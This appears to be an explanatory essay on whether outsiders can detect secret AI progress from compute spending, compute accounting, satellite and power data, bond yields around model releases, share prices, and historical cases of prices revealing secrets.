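Short-term compute purchases can tell an observer more about recent private developments than the $900.9 billion total can. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took an extra $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. However, Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, so popular products are again the more likely explanation. The $5 billion figure also became public only in November.

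Construction delays affect the timing of spending too. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. An observer who saw only the lower number might have thought Microsoft had become less optimistic.

Competitors' orders are not independent evidence. If one hyperscaler learns something encouraging and four others increase their orders to keep up, the total rises as if all five had learned it. Companies may also build too much without any news. If five companies each build enough to serve 30% of the market, together they build 150% of the capacity the market needs.

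Suppliers sometimes take on part of the buyer's risk. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has agreed to cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $15 billion, Broadcom would pay

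0.725 × 40 − 15 = $14 billion.

An analyst quoted in the article thinks Broadcom needs such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, so the guarantees don't necessarily reflect any knowledge of Anthropic's models. They can still lead to bigger orders. In the earlier example, if a supplier halved the developer's cost per GPU to $10,000, the developer would increase its order from 108,000 to 125,000 GPUs, the same increase as after the news about the better model.

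The company that builds a data centre may know little about its tenant's research. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which treats the figures as reported because OpenAI didn't file them. Microsoft can see how much capacity OpenAI rents, but it can build more without knowing what OpenAI's next model can do, as long as it has a signed contract and believes OpenAI will pay.

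Even a spending forecast from a company that rents data centres is weak evidence of private AI progress. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July its presentation said $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20% below its internal plan. The July forecast may have been based partly on sales that never came, so the 43% increase was not necessarily a sign of private progress.

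### Inferring beliefs from investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use capital spending to estimate what managers believe about AI. They assume that companies invest to make money, then ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even. Their data cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

In their model, the AI sector's output is

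output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where z is productivity and K is capital, meaning chips and data centres. Companies add capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover the investors' required return of 15% and depreciation of 25% a year. The amount of capital they want turns out to be proportional to z. If a technological boom makes the sector x times as productive, companies will want x times as much capital.

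The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced worn-out equipment, which implies a capital stock of 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. The boom then arrives before 2024. Companies expand to the new level in the first year, while also replacing a quarter of the old stock, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, so

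620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 3 × 0.25x) = 2,452,

which gives x ≈ 2.7. Managers are investing as if AI-sector productivity had risen by a factor of 2.7.

This number is less certain than the equation suggests. More than two fifths of the total is the paper's own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. If spending stayed at the $755 billion forecast for 2026, x would be 2.4. The result also depends on how much of the 2022 spending went to AI. If half of that spending paid for things like warehouses and offices, and that amount stayed constant, x would be about 4.4.

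To forecast growth, Wachter and Wachter add a two-year window in which another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving each year. That gives a 25% chance of no further boom, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Their abstract gives 5 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030 in the lowest scenario and 58 in the highest, though their introduction puts the highest at about 40. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will happen, and did not estimate it from the investment data. For later years, they use the stock market's dividend yield to estimate a chance of about 4% a year.

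The 2.7 figure reflects the beliefs of managers at five companies, and those beliefs may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or that companies could be overbuilding in a race each hopes to win. They also note that cautious managers might invest too little, in which case 2.7 would be too low.

The same calculation for each company gives little sign that private knowledge drives the spending. It implies a factor of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. If private knowledge explained the differences, Alphabet or Meta would probably have the highest factor, because they train frontier models themselves. Oracle mainly builds for tenants. Its factor is probably so high because it spent only $5 billion in 2022 and then signed a very large customer, OpenAI, which may account for around 45% of its order backlog.

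### Counting a developer's compute

Compute accounting is a way to estimate how much compute a single developer might be hiding. An outsider estimates the developer's total capacity, then subtracts the compute used to serve customers and to train publicly known models. The remainder must be research, internal use or idle chips.

For OpenAI, capacity is the easiest part to estimate because the company has disclosed its power use: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power, and estimates 1.74 million for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The conversion requires knowing which chips a developer has, because newer ones do more work per watt. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1,940 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1,090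 in 2025. Applying the 2023 figure to 2025 would underestimate OpenAI's computing power by 44%.

Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Estimates of the compute used to serve customers can be badly wrong. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion serving customers and had revenue of $1.16 billion, a serving cost of 88 cents per dollar of revenue. An outsider who applied that ratio to its revenue of $16.29 billion a year later would have estimated serving costs of $14.3 billion, when the actual figure was $2.38 billion. The estimate would have exceeded Anthropic's whole compute bill of $8.95 billion, leaving a negative amount for all other compute.

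Known training runs explain little of what is left. Epoch AI cites press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute whose cost it spread over several years. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that research and development used about $5 billion of compute, but that the final training runs of released models cost only about $500 million, or roughly 10%. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. This was mostly the normal cost of developing models, but an outsider who saw it might have suspected a huge secret project.

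The table shows more recent figures for the share of both companies' compute spending that did not go toward serving customers. The Anthropic figures are minimum estimates that Tom's Hardware made from the company's filing.

| Developer and period | Share for training, research and internal use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% |
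| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% |

The increase at Anthropic fits METR's finding that the company was using more AI in its research. But serving each customer also became cheaper, which would have raised the share on its own. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the remainder between training new models and running existing ones internally.

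Changes in the compute used to train released models can also mislead. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An outsider who tracked only released models would have thought OpenAI's research was slowing.

### Could the method find a secret project?

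Suppose an outsider estimates a developer's capacity at 100 units, give or take 20%, and the compute that serves customers at 50 units, give or take 30%. The remainder is 50 units. If the two errors are independent and the ranges are standard deviations, the error in the remainder is

√(20² + 15²) = 25 units.

A secret project that used 15 units, nearly a third of the developer's research compute, would be smaller than this error.

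Suppose the outsider knows that ordinary research takes 50 units and that a secret project would add 15 more. She estimates the remainder at 65, exactly the total expected if the project exists. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, because her estimates are imprecise enough that she would often get 65 without any project. If she had thought there was a 20% chance of a project, she should now think the chance is 23%.

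Her estimate of the remainder is somewhat better if she knows the share of capacity that serves customers instead of the amount. With a share of 50%, give or take 15 percentage points, the error falls to 18 units, which is still larger than a 15-unit project. To reduce the error to half the size of that project, she would have to know capacity to within about 5% and the compute that serves customers to within about 11%.

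Better estimates can't solve the whole problem, because the developer might take the 15 units from ordinary experiments, which would leave the remainder unchanged. To notice that, an outsider would need to know how the developer was using its research compute.

Compute accounting can rule out very large hidden projects at smaller developers, but it rules out much less at the largest ones. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had 615,000 H100-equivalents of AI capacity at the end of 2025, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000, so SpaceX could not have been secretly running a project that needed a million. Epoch AI also estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and about half of OpenAI's 1.74 million were available for research.

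### Satellite images and power data

Satellite images can show a data centre's foundations, cooling equipment and electrical substation months before it opens. Permits and grid applications list how much power it may draw. Together they can reveal capacity that a company hasn't announced, and they make it hard to hide a large new site.

Images and power records are less useful for estimating the remainder. Even if they allowed the outsider in the example to measure capacity perfectly, she would still be unsure how much compute serves customers. Her error would fall from 25 units to 15, which is as large as the project she was looking for.

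An image of a building also doesn't identify its user. When Anthropic leased the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, one frontier developer replaced another, and the outside of the building didn't need to change. Images of Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, could show its size but not which model OpenAI was training there. Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Secures Funding for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract Targets* reports that Oracle identified the model as Astra in a statement about its finances.

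Hourly electricity use does not reliably show what a data centre is doing. Customers are busier during the day, while a training run can continue all night, but a developer with a shared pool of chips can switch them to research when customers log off, which keeps power use fairly steady. Even a site that clearly ran all night could be training next month's public model, testing hundreds of small ideas or running a secret model.

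## Bond and share prices around AI news

US government bonds aren't directly tied to any AI developer, data centre or chip, so if their prices move when AI advances, the likely reason is that investors expect AI to change the whole economy. Chip rents and construction budgets can't show this, because they would rise even if investors thought AI was only a profitable new kind of software.

### Why growth or extinction should raise interest rates

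A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond until the government repays it. When a bond's price rises, its yield falls. The real yield is the return after inflation. The US Treasury sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real interest rates fairly directly.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise real rates whether it goes well or badly. By transformative they mean at least as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect extinction have no use for savings either. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest version of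 the theory,

real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × growth + yearly extinction risk.

Impatience is how much more people value consumption this year than the same consumption next year. Growth means growth in consumption per person. Risk aversion is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

If impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would raise it to 8%. If instead AI that served human purposes raised growth to 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use, the rate would be 31%.

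The growth part of the formula has some historical support. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The data start in 1985 at the earliest, and none of the four countries has come close to 30% growth. The periods also overlap, so the charts contain far fewer independent observations than they appear to.

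There is no historical record of human extinction, so the evidence comes from people who learn that they will live longer or die sooner than they thought. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the theory, though someone who expects to die early while others live on may behave differently from someone who expects everyone to die.

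### Two readings of low yields

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. The yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. The UK had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Yields this low were hard to reconcile with a high chance of either explosive growth or extinction.

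They offered two interpretations. Either investors were right and transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating AI and anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on higher rates. They put the potential profit in the US Treasury market alone at $1 trillion or more.

If the second interpretation is right, there could be private progress that bond prices don't reflect. A developer's staff might have excellent evidence that transformative AI is close, but they own a tiny part of a market worth about $30 trillion. In the earlier model of many traders, a price removes about 4% of an observer's uncertainty when one trader in ten is informed, but only 0.0004% when one in a thousand is.

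In 2025 the 30-year real yield was about 2.5%, higher than in 2022 but far below 31%. Investors could still have thought explosive growth was possible, because the 31% figure assumes both that everyone is certain it will happen and that it has already begun.

Suppose instead that growth stays at 2% for 20 years and may then jump to 30% for the next ten. A bond that pays $100 after 30 years would be worth about $41 if the boom never came and $3.70 if it was certain. Investors who are unsure should pay an average of these two prices, weighted by the chance of each outcome.

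| Chance of the boom | Price today | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41.20 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37.50 | 3.3% |
| 25% | $31.80 | 3.9% |
| 50% | $22.50 | 5.1% |
| 100% | $3.70 | 11.6% |

A 10% chance of the greatest boom in history adds only about a third of a percentage point to long-term yields. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they reveal little about whether investors put the chance at 5% or 15%.

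The rise from 1.6% to about 2.5% is as large as the difference between the rows for 0% and 25%. Heavy government borrowing can also push up yields by a percentage point, so the rise doesn't mean investors had come to see a 25% chance of a boom. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

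### Why the link might fail

People also save because they are worried, which the simple formula leaves out. When growth is uncertain, the formula has an extra term that subtracts half the square of risk aversion times the variance of growth. If risk aversion is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by 2 points. But if the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the extra term lowers the rate by ½ × 4 × 0.01, which is also 2 points. News that makes people both more hopeful and much less certain could therefore leave yields unchanged.

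The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another problem, which is that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues discuss a related argument by the economist Philip Trammell about new goods. A rich person in 1900 couldn't buy antibiotics at any price. If she had known that they would go on sale in the 1940s, she would have had a good reason to save, however rich she expected to be by then. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, extra money might stay just as useful to them as they get richer, and faster growth wouldn't raise rates. Faster growth also wouldn't raise rates if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates.

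Who gets richer also matters, because if AI enriches only a small group, everyone else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people's saving decisions affect the bond market more because they have more to invest, and that the economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. This may be true once a boom has spread through the economy, but it is less convincing for the years before, when workers might reasonably fear for their jobs.

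Interest rates can rise ahead of transformative AI even if its gains are unequal. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that how much automated labour each household controls will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the paper's model, rates rise substantially before then.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

The level of bond yields is weak evidence about AI because too many other things affect it. Changes in yields around dated AI news are easier to interpret, because unrelated influences should roughly cancel out over many dates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) is an event study of this kind, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

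Yields on US government bonds fell around these releases, at some maturities by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Many other events moved bond markets in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the fall was a coincidence. In their permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. The p-value is roughly the probability of getting a result as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect on yields. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

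Random dates aren't a perfect comparison, because developers may hurry to respond to each other's releases. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real spacing between releases and sliding the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases don't affect yields, the true alignment should look much like the shifted ones. The test needs a lot of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.

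Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about the speed of AI progress from bad news. They used a popular question about when the first general AI system will appear on Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts without betting money. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. The p-values in the table account for the many maturities tested at once.

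| Releases | Trading days before and after | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with good news | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence that bond yields fall around good news is fairly strong in the shorter window and weaker in the longer one. Some dates are unusual, such as GPT-4's release four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but dropping any single date gives similar results. Dropping any two or three doesn't change the direction of the effect, though some combinations make it statistically insignificant. The fall in long-term yields also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

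Oddly, yields didn't rise around the bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect the news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the good ones. Nearly all of those increases came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023.

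### What investors might have been thinking

According to the simple formula, a fall in real yields means investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi count unlimited abundance as extreme too, since nobody would then need the money from a bond. They looked at the part of the real yield that covers the years after the first ten, when AI might have begun to affect growth. It fell by 0.098 percentage points more around the average release than at other times.

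With risk aversion of 2, expected annual growth would have to fall by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points to produce this. If growth expectations didn't change, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have to fall by the full 0.098 points. Smaller falls in both could also produce it.

Neither figure looks plausible when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which would reduce a forecast of 2% a year to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would then have to have believed in November 2022 that the chance was at least 2.93% a year, or about one in four per decade, and to have steadily lowered that estimate as AI improved.

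Andrews and Farboodi were also able to test whether changing beliefs about extinction or abundance fully explain the bond price changes. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would be equally useless after either outcome, so a change in the chance of those outcomes should move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ratio rose for bonds with at least about nine years left to maturity, so something else must have changed as well.

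Other economists have tried to explain how yields could fall on good news. In Maresca's second model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The households whose saving determines the yield on safe bonds gain little and may lose income from work, so they save more. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe real rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's 2025 model, which used different but also reasonable assumptions, had AI raising rates.

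Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, also begins with unequal gains. In the January version, the owners of capital receive most of the benefit from AI and save a growing share of it, which can push rates down. A later version finds that optimism first raises the real rate, because companies need money to build, and that the rate is lower only after the economy has accumulated much more capital. Developers and cloud companies were still building rapidly between 2022 and 2025, so the later version fits the falling yields less well.

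*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, looks at the government's finances instead. Tax revenue rises with the economy, but most government spending doesn't. The paper cites official US estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue while its mandatory spending fell by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so good news about AI makes US debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield on it.

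Kung and Paron calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4%. They say this would lower yields by 70 basis points in one place and by 101 in another. The ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's data. On Kung and Paron's figures, this would mean that each release raised expected growth by about 0.01 points. Depending on the theory, a similar fall in yields can mean slightly higher growth or noticeably lower growth.

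The theory that good news about AI makes US government debt safer is the easiest to check, because investors can buy insurance against a US default. If the theory were right, that insurance should have become cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. Congress might also spend a windfall from AI on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s, and bondholders would then gain little.

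In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the investment company PIMCO concludes from this research that AI may lower real interest rates in the medium term, even if it eventually makes the economy grow faster. An investor who agrees would buy bonds on good AI news, while one who accepts the original argument of Chow and colleagues would sell them.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

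Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026) repeated the analysis in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, including several from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Fifteen trading days after the release of a closed AI model, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was 13 to 18 basis points lower than its usual trend would predict, while after an open-weight release it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. With all the releases combined, the effect was close to zero. The rise after open-weight releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some of Björkegren's checks it is hard to tell from chance, but the difference between the two groups is more robust.

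This is a problem for anyone who wants to use yields to measure AI progress, because forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If yields responded to progress itself, they should have moved in the same direction around both. Björkegren also found no consistent difference in how yields responded to stronger and weaker models, or to models near the frontier and far behind it. He found no meaningful difference between good and bad news on Metaculus, a split that matters a great deal in Andrews and Farboodi's results. But when Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good news, though the result was less significant.

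Investors may care who will profit from AI as well as how good it is. A closed model mainly benefits its developer, while an open one lets thousands of companies build their own systems. Those companies may need to borrow to do so, which would push yields up. Developers of open and closed models may also have released them under different market conditions by chance. With fewer than 25 releases in each group, Björkegren can't rule this out.

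Nobody has measured how bond yields respond to news of a model that a developer keeps entirely to itself, and these studies give little basis for predicting whether they would rise or fall.

### Why yields move before a release

In Andrews and Farboodi's data, bond yields start to fall about 10 to 15 trading days before a new model is released to the public. Björkegren finds that most of the movement comes in the last seven trading days before release and that yields are stable afterward. Bond trading by people who knew about unreleased models would produce this pattern.

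Some outsiders see models early. METR had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. This early access roughly matches Björkegren's timing, though it is a little late to explain a fall that begins two or three weeks ahead. Developers' employees know about the models even earlier.

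But trading on this knowledge would have been difficult. To profit, an engineer who knew that an excellent closed model was about to appear would have had to buy Treasury bonds, although standard theory implies selling them. Nvidia shares would have been a more obvious choice, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around releases, apart from short periods early in the window. They also found no systematic change in the volume of Treasury trading. This is weak evidence against insider trading, since a few insiders' orders would hardly show in such a large market, but orders that small also couldn't have moved yields by ten basis points.

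Leaks could have moved yields if they reached large investors. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on GPT-5's release date began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the model came out, and that information about how much better it would be had been trickling out for months. But once journalists and analysts are discussing a leak, it is no longer private, so a fall in yields at that stage shows public anticipation.

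Other releases may have caused some of the movement before a release. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, which had about 250 trading days, so the 15 trading days before a typical release that year contained about one other release. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google released new models within a week of each other, so any change in yields measured before Google's release includes days that followed OpenAI's. The regressions in both studies separate the effects of overlapping releases, but only by assuming that every release in a group has the same effect.

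Public anticipation and overlapping releases seem more likely than insider trading to explain most of the early fall in yields. Researchers could test this by comparing surprise releases with those preceded by detailed rumours. If insiders were responsible, yields should also fall before the surprise releases. The comparison would need many more than 30 releases.

Even a real effect of this size would barely help an observer detect one secret model. Suppose that private progress lowers yields by an average of 10 basis points over six weeks, and that yields normally move by about 30 basis points either way in that time. If an observer sees a fall of 10 points, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. If she started with a 20% chance that some developer had made a large private advance, she should raise it to 21%. A fall of 30 points would bring her to about 25%. Andrews and Farboodi can find a pattern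 because averaging over 30 releases reduces the noise, but an observer worried about a particular hidden model has only one change in yields to examine.

### Why share prices are ambiguous too

Shares in AI companies seem like a better place to look than government bonds, but expected growth affects share prices in two opposing ways. If a share's dividends grow at a constant rate, then

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth).

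A share that will pay $4 next year is worth $100 if investors require a 7% return and expect 3% growth. If AI raises expected growth throughout the economy to 5% and risk aversion is 1, interest rates also rise by 2 points, so the required return becomes 9% and the share is still worth $100. With risk aversion of 2, rates rise by 4 points and the share is worth $67. With risk aversion of 0.5, rates rise by 1 point and the share is worth $133.

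A higher chance of extinction would lower share prices in any case. A fall in share prices after AI news might therefore reflect slower progress, faster progress or greater danger. This is one reason Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates.

The formula treats a share as a slice of the whole economy. A company such as Nvidia can also gain or lose from its position within the AI industry, so an advance in AI may hurt its shareholders.

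### DeepSeek's delayed effect on Nvidia

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, with a technical report explaining how it had kept computing costs low. In it, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. This was far less than many investors thought a model of that quality needed. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

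Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by a record $589 billion. The usual explanation is that investors had realised developers might need fewer Nvidia chips. By then, DeepSeek's R1 model had been available for a week, and the report on its V3 model for a month.

Part of that delay may have been reasonable. DeepSeek's cost figures were hard to verify in December, and R1 gave investors a reason to take them more seriously, because it performed about as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI had on sale. But even R1 had been public for four full trading days before the fall. The main change over the weekend just before the fall was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its chatbot reached the top of Apple's US download chart and newspapers around the world wrote about it.

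The shares rose by about 9% the next day but were still about 10% below their starting point. They reached a new record in late June. Investors could have had a good reason to change their minds, since cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that demand for chips rises. But much else happened in those five months, so the recovery doesn't prove that investors who sold in January were wrong about DeepSeek.

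If the price of one of the world's most closely watched shares can take a month to reflect a document that anyone could download, its stability is very weak evidence about any progress developers are keeping secret.

The direction of a price move is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an American developer had discovered DeepSeek's methods in mid-2024 and told nobody. An employee who sold Nvidia shares because she expected demand for chips to fall would have been right on 27 January 2025, when the price dropped, but wrong by that summer, after it had recovered. If an observer had seen the price slip as she sold, he would probably have concluded that AI progress was slowing.

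### When neocloud shares and chip rents disagree

Neoclouds' share prices can move in the opposite direction to chip rents, mainly because of long-term contracts and debt.

An imaginary neocloud has 100,000 GPUs. It rents out 90% of them on long contracts and the rest at the current market price. Both rates are $2.40 per GPU-hour, so its revenue is about $2.1 billion a year. If market rents rise by 40%, only the 10% of chips not on long contracts earn more, which adds $84 million. If the company also has to refinance $3 billion of debt that year at a rate 4 percentage points higher, it pays an extra $120 million in interest, so its profit falls by $36 million despite the higher rents.

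CoreWeave has some of these features. Few of its contracts were up for renewal in 2025. Chip rents had risen over the year to November 2026, but its bonds yielded 18% that month, which suggests that investors had serious doubts about whether it would repay them in full.

Scarce memory or a late grid connection can raise rents while hurting a neocloud that has promised capacity at a fixed price, because the neocloud has to pay more for its servers or wait longer for its first income from them. Its shares should then fall, especially if it has borrowed heavily.

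Neocloud share prices can help explain a rise in rents. If demand from developers is growing, whether because of popular products or private progress, neoclouds should be able to sign new contracts on better terms, which gives their shares a reason to rise too. If their shares fall while rents rise, a supply problem or more expensive borrowing becomes more likely, and the rise in rents is weaker evidence of private progress than it would be alone.

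## Trades by people who knew a secret

Insider trading is hard to detect in government bond prices, because a secret about one company makes little difference to such a large market. A secret that could transform a small company's profits should be easier to detect in that company's share price, and economists have tested this using past secrets.

### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. He and his colleagues knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb and wondered which metal it would use as fuel. The engineers refused to tell them. Alchian looked up which companies produced the candidate metals and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen sharply, so he circulated a memo that named lithium. Two days later RAND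 told him to withdraw it.

The memo is now lost, but Newhard (2014) collected the share prices again in *The stock market speaks*. Castle Bravo, the first American test of a bomb with solid lithium fuel, took place on 1 March 1954 and was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. The table covers the two months before the test, the month of the test and the whole year.

| Company | Metal | January–February 1954 | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
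|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | – | +5% | +3% | +43% |

Lithium Corporation stands out, and Alchian was right, but the recorded prices don't match his memory. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. The shares were at $3.50 in mid-September and $5.13 at the end of the year, and they didn't reach $13 until three weeks after the test. He was speaking decades later and may have confused the dates or the prices.

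In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested whether the rise in late 1953 was unusual enough to justify Alchian's conclusion. Struby used prices from January to July 1953 to estimate each company's normal returns, then added up the differences between actual and normal returns from August onwards. Lithium Corporation's total was statistically significant for some weeks in November and December. But the result is fragile. It gets weaker if the estimate of normal returns uses prices only through June, and mostly disappears if the estimate also uses prices from after the bomb test. Those later prices may reflect the bomb's success, so it isn't clear that including them gives a better answer.

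Some of the rise also had public explanations. On 30 November the company reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of 1953, up from 3 cents a year earlier, and demand for lithium in grease and ceramics was growing. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named the company as a producer. The shares rose 49% in January, but the article could have caused only the gains in the last two trading days of the month.

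Alchian's question was also easier than the one facing an observer of AI. He knew there was a secret and had only four metals to choose from, so a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time. He could also look at a small company that sold little except lithium, whose sales were $3.2 million in 1954 and nearly quadrupled over the next two years. Newhard leaves out DuPont and Westinghouse, which also made candidate materials, because a bomb contract would hardly have affected the profits of such large companies. Most companies that sell to AI developers are also large, so a single contract would tend to have little effect on their profits.

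### Secret orders to overthrow governments

One successful guess can't show how often prices reveal secrets. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) examined 22 secret decisions about coups in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile between 1952 and 1973. Each country's government had seized or threatened to seize foreign companies' property, so those companies could expect to benefit if the government fell. The decisions include approvals by presidents and intelligence chiefs, large grants of money, and cancellations, which should have lowered share prices. Their dates come from planning documents that the US government later declassified.

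Dube and colleagues measured each company's exposure as the value of its seized assets divided by its market value. They then estimated how much the shares of a company with 100% exposure would have risen, beyond what the wider market could explain, in the four trading days starting with the decision. The average was 9.4%, rising to 13.4% after 16 days. The standard error in the table is the typical size of the error in each estimate.

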